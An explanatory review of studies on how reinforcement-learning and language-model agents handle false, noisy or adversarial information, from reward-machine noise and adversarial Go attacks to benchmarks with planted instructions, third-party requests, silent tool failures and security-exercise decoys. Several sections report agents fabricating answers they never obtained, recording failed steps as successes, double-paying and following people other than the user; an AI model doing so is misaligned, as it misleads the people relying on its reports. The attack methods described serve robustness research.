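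Most importantly, these agents never received false information. Random jumps give an agent no reason to distrust what is on the screen, whereas false signs on the ten-fork path call for a different policy. With enough practice, matched training should outperform clean training there by a wide margin.

### When the agent's reports are false

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents trained on clean information performed when that information became false. Each agent tracked its progress through a task using a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages. At each step, a detector reported events such as "button pressed" or "cookie in this room", and these reports could move the agent to another stage. The agent learned a separate policy for each stage.

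The researchers trained ten agents in each of two small worlds, giving them accurate reports until the agents succeeded every time. In the test, the researchers falsified each report with a fixed probability, either by removing one event or by swapping it for another at random. Each agent played 1,000 test episodes of up to 500 steps.

In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent succeeds by eating it. In SymbolWorld, the first room displays a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, that indicates which symbol the agent must find in the other rooms. Reaching any symbol there ends the episode.

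| False reports | CookieWorld: success | CookieWorld: steps when successful | SymbolWorld: success | SymbolWorld: steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35.8 | 100% | 18.6 |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37.2 | 99.3% | 19.1 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41.4 | 96.6% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45.0 | 92.9% | 22.4 |

When 30 per cent of reports were false, a successful run included about twelve false reports in CookieWorld and six in SymbolWorld. Most individual errors were therefore harmless in both worlds.

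An agent in SymbolWorld is especially vulnerable when it reads its instruction. If a false report swaps the symbol at that moment, the agent will go to the wrong one even if every later report is accurate. All the failures in SymbolWorld were of this kind, with the agent reaching a wrong symbol. But random errors seldom swap the symbol at that moment, and the failure rate was only between 7 and 14 per cent of the error rate at every noise level tested. A liar who could choose the moment would need just one false report, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how these agents would cope with deception.

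CookieWorld takes about twice as many steps, and the agent doesn't know in advance where the cookie will be. It has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has searched, so a false report can mislead it at more points. Nodari and Cerutti also note that SymbolWorld has more possible events, which presumably makes a random swap less likely to produce a believable false instruction.

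In every CookieWorld failure, the agent reached the 500-step limit without eating a cookie, although it could have pressed the button again for a new one. One possible reason is that a false report of eating the cookie moves the reward machine to its final stage, which has no exit. The agent's record of the task would then stay at that stage even though the agent could still complete the task.

The rise in steps is small because it excludes these failures. If each failure counts as 500 steps, the average CookieWorld episode lasted about 219 steps with 30 per cent false reports, compared with 36 in the clean test. Nodari and Cerutti did not train any agents with false reports, so their results don't show whether doing so would have helped.

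### Slightly off the usual path

Even with accurate information, an agent can fail in a state it has never practised. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) showed this with deep Q-networks in Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by crossing the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. In training, the agents always started from the same position. Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the game so they could change one feature at a time before play began.

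In one example, they filled in a single line segment, which left the agent closer to completing the level, but it collected about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing a line. Agents trained on these two conditions from the start earned 77 and 90 per cent of the standard agent's normal reward, so both conditions were playable.

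The networks also overestimated how well they would do from unfamiliar states. One false report can lead an agent into a state it never reached in training, and the agent may then keep failing even if all its later information is accurate.

Witty and colleagues made some agents take 50 random actions at the start of each training episode. This more varied practice nearly doubled their reward in the altered games and from positions reached by human players. Training for longer from the usual start did not help, and slightly reduced performance in the altered games. The agents that began with random actions still received only accurate information, so clean training can prepare an agent for some of the consequences of a mistake if the training includes them.

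### The same network with new addresses

Changing names can be enough to make a familiar situation unfamiliar to an agent. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* trained attacking agents on five versions of a simulated network that differed only in the machines' addresses, then tested them on a sixth. The agents still received accurate information, and the same attack would have worked.

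One agent, a variant of the deep Q-network, won every episode on the training networks and none on the sixth network. An agent that acted at random won 6 per cent. The Q-network agent used a language model to turn a text description of the network into numbers, and the same situation produced very different numbers when the addresses changed. Another agent, a language model which had not been trained on the task, won 95 per cent of its episodes on the sixth network, so the task was solvable.

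The agent that won 65.5 per cent of the time replaced addresses with descriptions such as "a host with port 22 open". It also had built-in rules that excluded pointless actions, so the descriptions may not fully explain its win rate. Two other deep Q-networks, whose inputs also contained no addresses, won 25 and 35 per cent of episodes when trained and tested on the same network, but only about 2 per cent when trained on five versions and tested on the sixth. The cause of this drop is uncertain, because learning five versions may have been harder than learning one, but removing the addresses was clearly not enough to make a policy transfer.

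### What decides whether a clean-trained policy holds

A policy trained without noise is most likely to succeed when errors affect what happens in the world and the agent can see the result, as in noisy PacMan. Errors in the observations are often more damaging, as they were for the simulated runner that Gu and colleagues trained without noise. Errors that are always in the same direction can be worse still. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), robot-hand policies trained with random position errors of about 1 cm coped fairly well with random errors of 3 cm, but on a syringe task, a large constant offset made the policy perform worse than one that received no information about the object's position.

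The damage also depends on whether the agent can recover, and on whether its training covered the states it would have to recover from. Suppose a wrong branch on the ten-fork path loses the walker 5 points and leads back to the same fork instead of ending the walk. If the signs are right 90 per cent of the time, a walker that follows each sign and tries the other branch after a mistake always finishes, and scores 95 points on average. Inspecting every fork would earn 80, so trusting the signs is again the better policy.

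But a walker trained on accurate signs has never had to return to a fork. If it has learned only to follow the sign, it will take the same wrong branch each time it returns, and will still finish only 34.9 per cent of its walks. Practice at returning to forks could teach it to try the other branch, even if every sign it saw in training was accurate.

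## Language-model agents when the same task becomes noisy

The researchers who trained agents in small simulated worlds controlled what those agents learned from, but outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on. Pretraining text contains many errors and lies, and later training with tools may include failed searches and broken commands, so there is no reason to assume that a model's training was clean. Experimenters can still give the same model the same task twice, once in reliable conditions and once in less reliable ones. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) measures the effect of unreliable tools as the absolute drop in performance between the two, with the policy held fixed. The drop shows how sensitive an agent is to noise, but not how much of that sensitivity comes from clean training, because there is no differently trained copy of the model for comparison.

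Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they act. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models try to make sense of noise, rather than discard it, because developers filter noise out of their training data. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation by inspecting the data or training a model.

### Errors from users and errors from tools

Wang and colleagues built AgentNoiseBench in February 2026 from existing tests of customer service, everyday services such as deliveries, and questions that require several searches. They ran 24 models four times on each task. A language model inserted errors as the agent worked, but had to keep the task solvable.

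In one example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a booking allows, and the correct answer is one. With user noise, the passenger might contradict themselves, go off topic or leave out a detail. With tool noise, the booking system might return a service error, omit some fields or describe a first-class ticket with three suitcases.

Performance fell by 20.8 per cent on average. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, as a simple average over all the model settings that Wang and colleagues list.

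| Tasks | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 63.6 | 56.5 | 41.8 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 41.4 | 33.5 | 31.8 |
| Search questions | 36.4 | not tested | 29.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tool noise does more damage than user noise. They argue that a model can often guess what a muddled request means, but can't guess a fact that only the tool could have supplied. In customer service, tool noise lowered scores by three times as many points as user noise, but the difference was small on VitaBench. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also found the sharpest drops when the errors were in what tools returned. But Xu and colleagues found that the most damaging kind of error depended on the work. In tasks across several software applications, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. In banking, consulting and legal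 tasks, faulty instructions about procedure did the most damage, but only slightly more than several other errors.

Among the tool errors in AgentNoiseBench, outright failures were the most harmful, and errors in the middle of a task generally did more damage than errors near the beginning or end. The breakdown by type of error needs some caution, though, because some noisy scores match the clean scores so exactly that separate runs would almost never produce them. For all 16 model settings listed for airline tasks, the score with users who test the limits of the rules matches the clean score to a tenth of a percentage point. The same is true of irrelevant tool data in the in-store tasks.

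Noise also changed the models' ranking. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-Max completed 87 per cent of the clean customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 81 per cent and o3 completed 70 per cent. With tool noise, GPT-5.2 completed 61 per cent, o3 57 per cent and Qwen3-Max 56 per cent.

Most of these models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones. Xu and colleagues' test from October 2026 covers more recent models, and ten models still lost an average of 21.8 per cent of their clean score on the professional tasks and 26.4 per cent on the software tasks. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from first place with 88.0 to seventh with 47.0. The two tests use different tasks and errors, so the similar averages don't mean that models made no progress between February and October.

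### One task in up to six versions

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, separated the effects of different hazards more carefully. Their test, BACKDROP, starts from 618 tasks in nine simulated apps for things like email, shopping and payments. Each task has a clean version, a separate version for each hazard that fits it, and a version with all of those hazards together. The instruction and correct final result are the same in every version.

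The four hazards are:

- a request from someone other than the user to change the task, such as a friend who wants a different amount or password;
- an instruction planted in a record that the agent has to read;
- a request for an action in an app that the task doesn't involve;
- an error message that leaves it unclear whether the agent's action took effect.

Lia and Dipta report results for 16 models that completed at least 30 per cent of the clean tasks. The last column shows the share of clean successes that each model lost, averaged across models.

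| Version | Average pass rate | Clean successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 69.5% | – |
| Planted instruction | 62.8% | 9.7% |
| Unclear error | 56.6% | 21.8% |
| Request outside the task | 53.6% | 19.3% |
| Another person's request | 37.7% | 42.2% |
| All hazards | 31.3% | – |

With all the hazards present, the pass rate fell by 38.2 percentage points. Of the 13 models that tried every task four times, 12 solved a smaller share of tasks at least once in four attempts with all the hazards than they solved on average in a single clean attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5 per cent of clean attempts but 29.5 per cent with all the hazards. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 29.5 per cent chance of success, four attempts would solve 75 per cent of the tasks. The model solved 44 per cent, so it was failing repeatedly on the same tasks.

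Only part of this loss comes from noisy or deceptive information. The unclear error is noise, and the planted instructions are often deceptive. But a friend's request can be sincere, and the agent must then decide whether the friend has the right to change the task. Lia and Dipta told the agents to do only what the user explicitly asked, but in most scenarios they also asked the agent to read the user's recent messages first. Some agents may have taken this to mean that the messages could revise the task, so the 42.2 per cent loss may partly reflect how they interpreted ambiguous instructions.

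Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most. The top five on clean tasks fell by 46.7 points on average, and the bottom five by 24.5. As a share of their clean scores, though, the bottom five lost more, at 56 per cent against 50 per cent for the top five. Stronger agents also encountered more of the hazards because they read more. Claude Fable 5.1 saw the other person's request in 96 per cent of runs and Qwen3.5 35B in 50 per cent. Avoiding a misleading message by never opening it is little evidence of good judgement.

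Some models did better when the test had more hazards. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6 per cent of tasks when the only hazard was another person's request, but 56.0 per cent when the other hazards were there too. The same happened with Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all among the five best models on clean tasks. One possible reason is that several odd requests together made these models more suspicious than one did. These results give evaluators a reason to test hazards separately as well as together.

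### An action that may or may not have worked

The unclear error is the most similar of the four to a fork on the ten-fork path, because the right response is to check. For example, an agent might make a payment and receive an error that could mean either that the payment failed or that it went through but the confirmation was lost. Trying again could pay twice, and giving up could leave the payment unmade, so the agent should check the account before deciding.

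Agents mishandled this error in about half of the runs where it was the only hazard, usually by repeating the action without checking. Many of these repeats did no harm because the app rejected them, but about 41 per cent had a duplicate effect, such as a second payment.

The loss was concentrated in weaker models. Qwen3.5 27B fell from 48.0 to 28.9 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.1 went from 96.6 to 96.2 and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8 to 91.0. This kind of noise therefore had almost no effect on the best models of 2026, but requests from other people made the same models fail many tasks, a difference that a single robustness score would not show.

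The pass rate can also fail to reflect the mistake. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay eight colleagues $200 each, and the error appeared after the first payment had gone through. In one attempt, the agent checked its payments and then paid the other seven. In another, it started again and paid the first colleague twice. Both attempts passed because the original grading program checked that the right people had received payments of $200, but not how many each had received.

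### A grid world where looking costs energy

The agents in AgentNoiseBench and BACKDROP can usually check something by taking an extra step. Checking takes more effort in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026). Its agents move around a grid, collect three keys and leave through a door, normally within 200 steps. They see only a window of five by five cells, each cell has up to a 20 per cent chance of being shown incorrectly, and moves can fail.

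An agent can use energy to see further or reveal hidden cells, but its moves become less reliable when its energy is low. Some tiles follow undisclosed rules and may produce a key, a hazard or nothing. Conditions change every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another place every 50, and the agent's abilities deteriorate after 100 steps. The instructions warn the agent that its observations may be misleading and that the world may change.

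Each model played 50 games at each grid size with all of these difficulties active.

| Model | 6×6: success | 6×6: score | 8×8: success | 8×8: score | 10×10: success | 10×10: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 5.5 | 40% | −4.4 | 26% | −28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 6.4 | 22% | −0.5 | 30% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | −0.2 | 28% | 5.0 | 38% | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 3.7 | 42% | −3.1 | 32% | −8.8 |
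| Qwen3-235B | 2% | −98.0 | 0% | – | 0% | – |

The scores are averages over successful games only, so they have the same weakness as the average among survivors on the ten-fork path. GPT-5 mini had the best score on the smallest grid but failed two thirds of the games there. It also looked more at the start of a game than the other leading models and finished its successful games in the fewest steps, which suggests that early checks reduced its wandering later. Qwen3 rarely looked, spent most of its energy at the start trying things out, and won one game in 150.

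Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking changes with the size of the grid, but several of these changes could be due to chance. One game changes a success rate by two percentage points, and the standard error of a rate near 50 per cent is about seven points. The deterioration after 100 steps can't have affected many of the successes, because the four better models averaged between 23 and 85 steps in the games they won.

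It is even less certain whether the ranking changes between clean and noisy conditions, because the table has no clean condition. In separate runs, the researchers varied the strength of one difficulty at a time, with the others switched off. They report that moderate noise in the observations sometimes improved GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3 Pro's results. But they ran only five games per setting, and with so few, two settings with the same true success rate of 50 per cent would differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. Showing that noise helps would take far more games. All five models also now have successors.

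### Believing a false record of success

An agent that works over many steps keeps a record of what it has done, and a false entry in that record can also mislead it, just as an outside source can. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied this in decision models, which are fast models that choose from a fixed list of options. A larger agent might use one to decide whether to continue or stop. The decision model receives the goal, the agent's record and the latest observation. If an action fails without an error message, it may be recorded as a success while the observation still shows the old situation.

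The researchers built 1,235 decision points from phone screens, a simulated household and an online shop. At each one, they changed either the record or the observation, but not both. The table shows how often a model treated a failed step as done when the record listed it as successful.

| Decision model | Phone | Household | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Kev-4B | 96% | 80% | 53% |
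| decider-12b | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Jev | 88% | 95% | 99% |

On phone tasks, adding the failed action to the record roughly tripled the probability that decider-4b declared the task complete, and adding a false claim of success then more than doubled it. Changing the screen to show that the action had worked raised the probability by only about 5 per cent. The ordinary language model underlying the 4-billion-parameter decision models was already influenced more by the claim than by the screen, so training it to make decisions did not create the bias.

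Language models can also produce such false records themselves. In 78 of 200 cases, a model with 9 billion parameters reported that a failed action had succeeded, even though it had seen descriptions of the screen before and after the action and had been asked to be critical. Three decision models that read these false summaries declared the task complete between 77 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 48 per cent when the summary was accurate. A single false sentence early in a task can therefore change the outcome, even if the model still has the correct information.

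Some of that information was even present in the models' internal activity without affecting their choices. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from this activity whether the last step had worked. On phone screens where the record listed the step as successful, the classifier separated real successes from failures with a score of 0.74 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' own choices scored 0.51 to 0.61. Like the agents that answered questions while their notes still listed several possibilities, these models had relevant evidence but acted without using it.

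The researchers then let the classifier block the agent's decision to finish or move on when it classified the last step as failed. To create enough failures, they made 30 per cent of actions fail silently in the household and the shop. On a simulated phone, the decisive tap failed 40 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 20 per cent on later ones.

| Live agent | Phone | Household | Shop |
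|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Blocking at random | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Blocking by the classifier | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

In the household, random blocking achieved most of the gain. About 80 per cent of the steps that the classifier checked there had failed, so trying again was usually right. In the shop, random blocking made results worse. Blocking a step helped only if the agent knew what to do next, and after a blocked purchase it often wandered off instead of selecting the missing option.

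These failure rates are high by design, and nobody has measured how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The decision models are also small or built for speed, so the percentages may not apply to the large models that perform best on BACKDROP.

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that don't

Silent failures are a problem for larger models too. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted a single fault into each run of 24 tasks and measured how often six models treated the result as a problem. They did so 91.3 per cent of the time after an explicit error message, but only 58.8 per cent of the time when the tool returned a wrong value that looked normal. The second figure overstates how well they detected the wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of runs without an inserted fault, although some of those runs contained genuine errors.

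In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the damage also began when an agent first read a faulty result and accepted it. In 6 to 26 per cent of the runs with a fault, the agent ended by confidently giving an answer that it had never obtained from its tools. Xu and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks that it had completed with clean information. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking. A false description of a tool did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool, presumably because the agent could still call the misdescribed tool without getting an error.

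Outright failures were the most harmful tool errors in AgentNoiseBench, probably because an agent can notice a failure and still have no way around it. Kraishan's results support this distinction between noticing a fault and recovering from it. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. The only fault that clearly reduced recovery was a message that a tool no longer existed, which agents usually noticed.

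When Kraishan also ran the tasks twice without any fault, the same model reached the same final state only 63.3 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ran each task once with a fault and once without would have attributed much of this ordinary variation to the fault.

Agents that do react often spend a lot of effort on it, which success rates do not measure. In Kraishan's test, up to 22.2 per cent of runs with some types of fault included at least three consecutive calls to the same tool, usually with small changes to the request. In Xu and colleagues' test, one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73 per cent more text on average in its successful runs when the information was bad. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

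### Warnings and the software around the model

Agents may report a wrong result even after being warned about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents with data services that returned wrong results without reporting an error. When a monitor attached a warning to a suspect result, the agents still reported that result as their answer 64.4 per cent of the time. Many agents mentioned the warning or expressed less confidence, so they had read it.

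The wording of instructions seems to matter. Kraishan found that adding an instruction to check each tool result did not improve detection. But in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), one sentence giving agents a specific way to report a failure cut dishonest answers about tenfold. The two results are compatible if agents find it easier to report a failure they have noticed than to notice one.

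A developer can also build the check into the software that runs the model, so that the agent never has to decide whether to make it. *DuMateBench* (2026) suggests that this software can make a large difference. It tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8, in five agent systems, and filled the workspace with old versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values. The five systems lost between 1.7 and 20.1 percentage points from the normal workspace to the noisiest one. DuMate, which shares its name with the benchmark, lost the least, so an independent test would be useful. The other four systems lost between 9.5 and 20.1 points with the same model and the same tasks. The drop under noise therefore depends on the whole system, and an evaluator who wants to compare models has to run them all in the same software.

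## Agents facing misleading sources and traps

An opponent can study a particular agent and look for whatever makes it fail, whereas an outdated file is the same for every agent. Researchers first measured how much damage such targeting can do in competitive games, using agents that had competed successfully against ordinary opponents.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, or training against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The new blocker had less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner but won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal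 blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The runner always received the blocker's true position. This information was misleading only because training had selected the positions for their effect on the runner, which counts as deception in the sense used here. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so odd behaviour alone did not have this effect.

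Gleave and colleagues then made a "blind" runner by replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical value.

| Runner | Wins against the normal blocker | Wins against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Blind to the blocker | 22% | 99% |

Ignoring the opponent helps the runner against an adversarial blocker but hurts it against an honest one. On these figures, the blind runner wins more often overall if more than about 27 per cent of its opponents are adversarial. The break-even share would probably be higher in practice, because the adversarial blocker had trained only against the runner that could see it, and a new one might learn to trip the blind runner. An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, but the trained runner did because it had not learned when to disregard what it saw.

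The attack worked better in some cases than in others. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were far from expert, so a stronger agent might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself.

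| Search steps by KataGo per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed only one move before it lost the ring. A human expert who studied the attacker's games used the same strategy, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

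KataGo's strength did not protect it because it gained that strength by playing against itself. If neither player ever attacks a ring, misjudging rings doesn't lose games, so reward can't correct the mistake. Accurate signposts create the same problem on the ten-fork path. The opponent in self-play is always trying to win, so the training is not entirely clean, but the agent faces only the attacks that its own copies find.

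Later attempts at defence support this explanation without proving it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

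- **More training on ring positions.** A retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against a May 2024 version that used 65,536 search steps per move. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent against a December 2023 version with less search.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games against it.
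- **A different kind of neural network.** It also lost to ring attacks, so the original network design was probably not the cause.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the trick can handle each variation about as easily as the last, but the defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings. The defences still helped somewhat, because attackers generally won less often when a defended program searched more.

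A trained policy that survives one search for weaknesses may fail another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, for instance, describes MADRID, a method that, without training an opponent, looks for situations in which a policy does badly.

 

MADRID also does not depend on how the policy works internally, which, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), makes it more general than the attacks on KataGo.

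### Planted decoys in security exercises

A trap can also work without being adapted to the agent it targets. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) planted fixed decoys in exercises for language-model security agents. The agent must find a weakness in a practice website and use it to recover a secret code. The researchers wrote 11 new exercises, so no model could have read the solutions in advance. Without decoys, six models each attempted every exercise five times and succeeded in 136 of 330 attempts, or 41 per cent.

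The researchers then added one trap at a time, without changing the weakness, the route to the solution or the program that checked the code. They reported results for the five exercises that the models had solved most often, because the effect of a trap can't be measured on an exercise that the agent would fail anyway. They did not tell the agents that a page might contain decoys.

| Family of trap | Number of traps | How it misleads | Effect on success |
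|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 4 | Points the agent towards a false goal | Large loss |
| Exploration bait | 3 | Advertises a tempting dead end | Large loss |
| False validation | 3 | Makes a wrong result look confirmed | Intermediate loss |
| Time sink | 3 | Suggests pointless extra work | Little change |
| False authority | 1 | Makes a hint look official | Little change |

GPT-OSS 120B had most of the large losses. With goal hijacks and exploration bait, it failed about half to two thirds of the tasks it had solved under clean conditions. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none of its successes. GPT-5 lost some, though it was tested on only the five most damaging traps.

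Traps increased the effort needed to succeed much more consistently. When agents still recovered the code, they typically took about 20 more turns and wrote about 2,000 more tokens of reasoning (tokens are short pieces of text). Successful clean runs mostly took 10 to 30 turns. In one exercise, Gemma took about 10 turns without a false confirmation and 49 with one, although it still succeeded in all five attempts.

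Golinelli and colleagues also recorded whether agents visited the decoys.

| Model | Clean success on the five exercises | Trapped runs that visited a decoy | Success after a visit | Success without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but did just as well when it visited one as when it didn't. It usually left after about four steps, whereas GPT-OSS spent about 14. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a decoy matters more for robustness than avoiding it. The difference between these two models fits that conclusion, but an agent that is already stuck has more reason to try a decoy, so visits may partly result from failure.

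The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers ran only five attempts for each combination of model, exercise and trap, and they did not add harmless text to measure how much extra effort a longer page takes by itself. They also chose the exercises with the best clean results and used those same results as the baseline, so a small decline would be likely even without traps. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

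### When a reliable colleague turns unreliable

A source with a record of being right, which the decoys lacked, is harder to doubt. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a source starts to give wrong answers. A language-model agent read five earlier questions and four peers' answers to each. One peer had always been right and the other three always wrong. The history did not show which answers were correct, so the agent had to work out whom to trust.

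The agent first summarised each peer's reliability. It then received a new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary, but not the original history. In the normal test, the reliable peer was right again. In the "flip" test, that peer was wrong and a previously unreliable one was right. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Alone | Trusted peer right | Trusted peer wrong |
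|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, to well below what it achieved alone, so it gave up correct answers that it could have found without help. In a version with 40 harder science questions, where the agent also had to name its most trustworthy peer, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97.5 to 35.0 per cent. GPT-5-mini gained less from a reliable peer but lost almost nothing when that peer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it checked the peer's answer against its own knowledge.

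Gemini may have been right to trust the peer, even though its score fell. Compared with working alone, trust raised its score by 11.1 points when the peer was right and lowered it by 38.9 points when the peer was wrong, so trust raises its score on average as long as the peer is wrong on fewer than about 22 per cent of later questions. For DeepSeek, the limit is about 31 per cent. A peer with a perfect record over five questions could easily be that reliable, unless somebody had built up the record in order to exploit it.

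Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to testing agents that learn to trust an accurate source and are then misled by it. It differs from clean training because the three models in the table formed their trust by reading a history, with no change to their weights, and because that history included peers who were always wrong. The agents therefore had practice in telling reliable peers from unreliable ones, but no experience of a reliable peer becoming unreliable.

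In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct answers in the presence of two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, then solved 73.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems when it could see these peers' answers, but only 5.4 per cent when both peers were wrong. A copy trained without peers solved 64.9 per cent, so a model of this size was capable of solving most of the problems.

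Swapping which peer was right reduced accuracy only to 62.2 per cent, so the model made little use of the peers' records. It seems to have learned to pick one of the answers on offer, which was safe in training because the right answer was always among them. The model did very badly when the right answer was missing. Accuracy fell less when the peers also showed their reasoning, from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent.

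### False passages in an honest group

In both of those experiments, the peers themselves gave wrong answers. Becker and colleagues instead studied groups in which every agent was honest but some had read a false passage. They tested three open-weight models on common-sense, moral and factual questions.

A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and filler text of similar length usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, so the harm came mainly from the false content rather than the added length.

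When one of three agents had read a false passage, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote among the same mix of agents answering separately. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others when a vote would have overruled it. When two or all three agents had read the passage, discussion often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. Even so, after discussion, groups in which everyone had read the passage were 14 to 47 points less accurate than groups in which nobody had.

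When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it was no more likely to adopt the peer's answer if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was also uninformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often, which gave them more chances to persuade them. Other agents adopted the false answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

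Becker and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the group voted. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped in some combinations, by 6 to 10 points. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, but no change was statistically significant. The warning could still lower accuracy by a few points in these cases, but its likely benefit is larger wherever false passages are common.

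A more elaborate defence, which added an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote, did worse. The agents had already stated their answers by the time it stepped in. It never improved accuracy, and in two combinations it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points.

### Doubting an honest warning

The one-sentence warning worked because agents acted on it. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which many agents ignored a true warning. Four agents, each running on a different model, choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, but the others don't know that anyone has this information.

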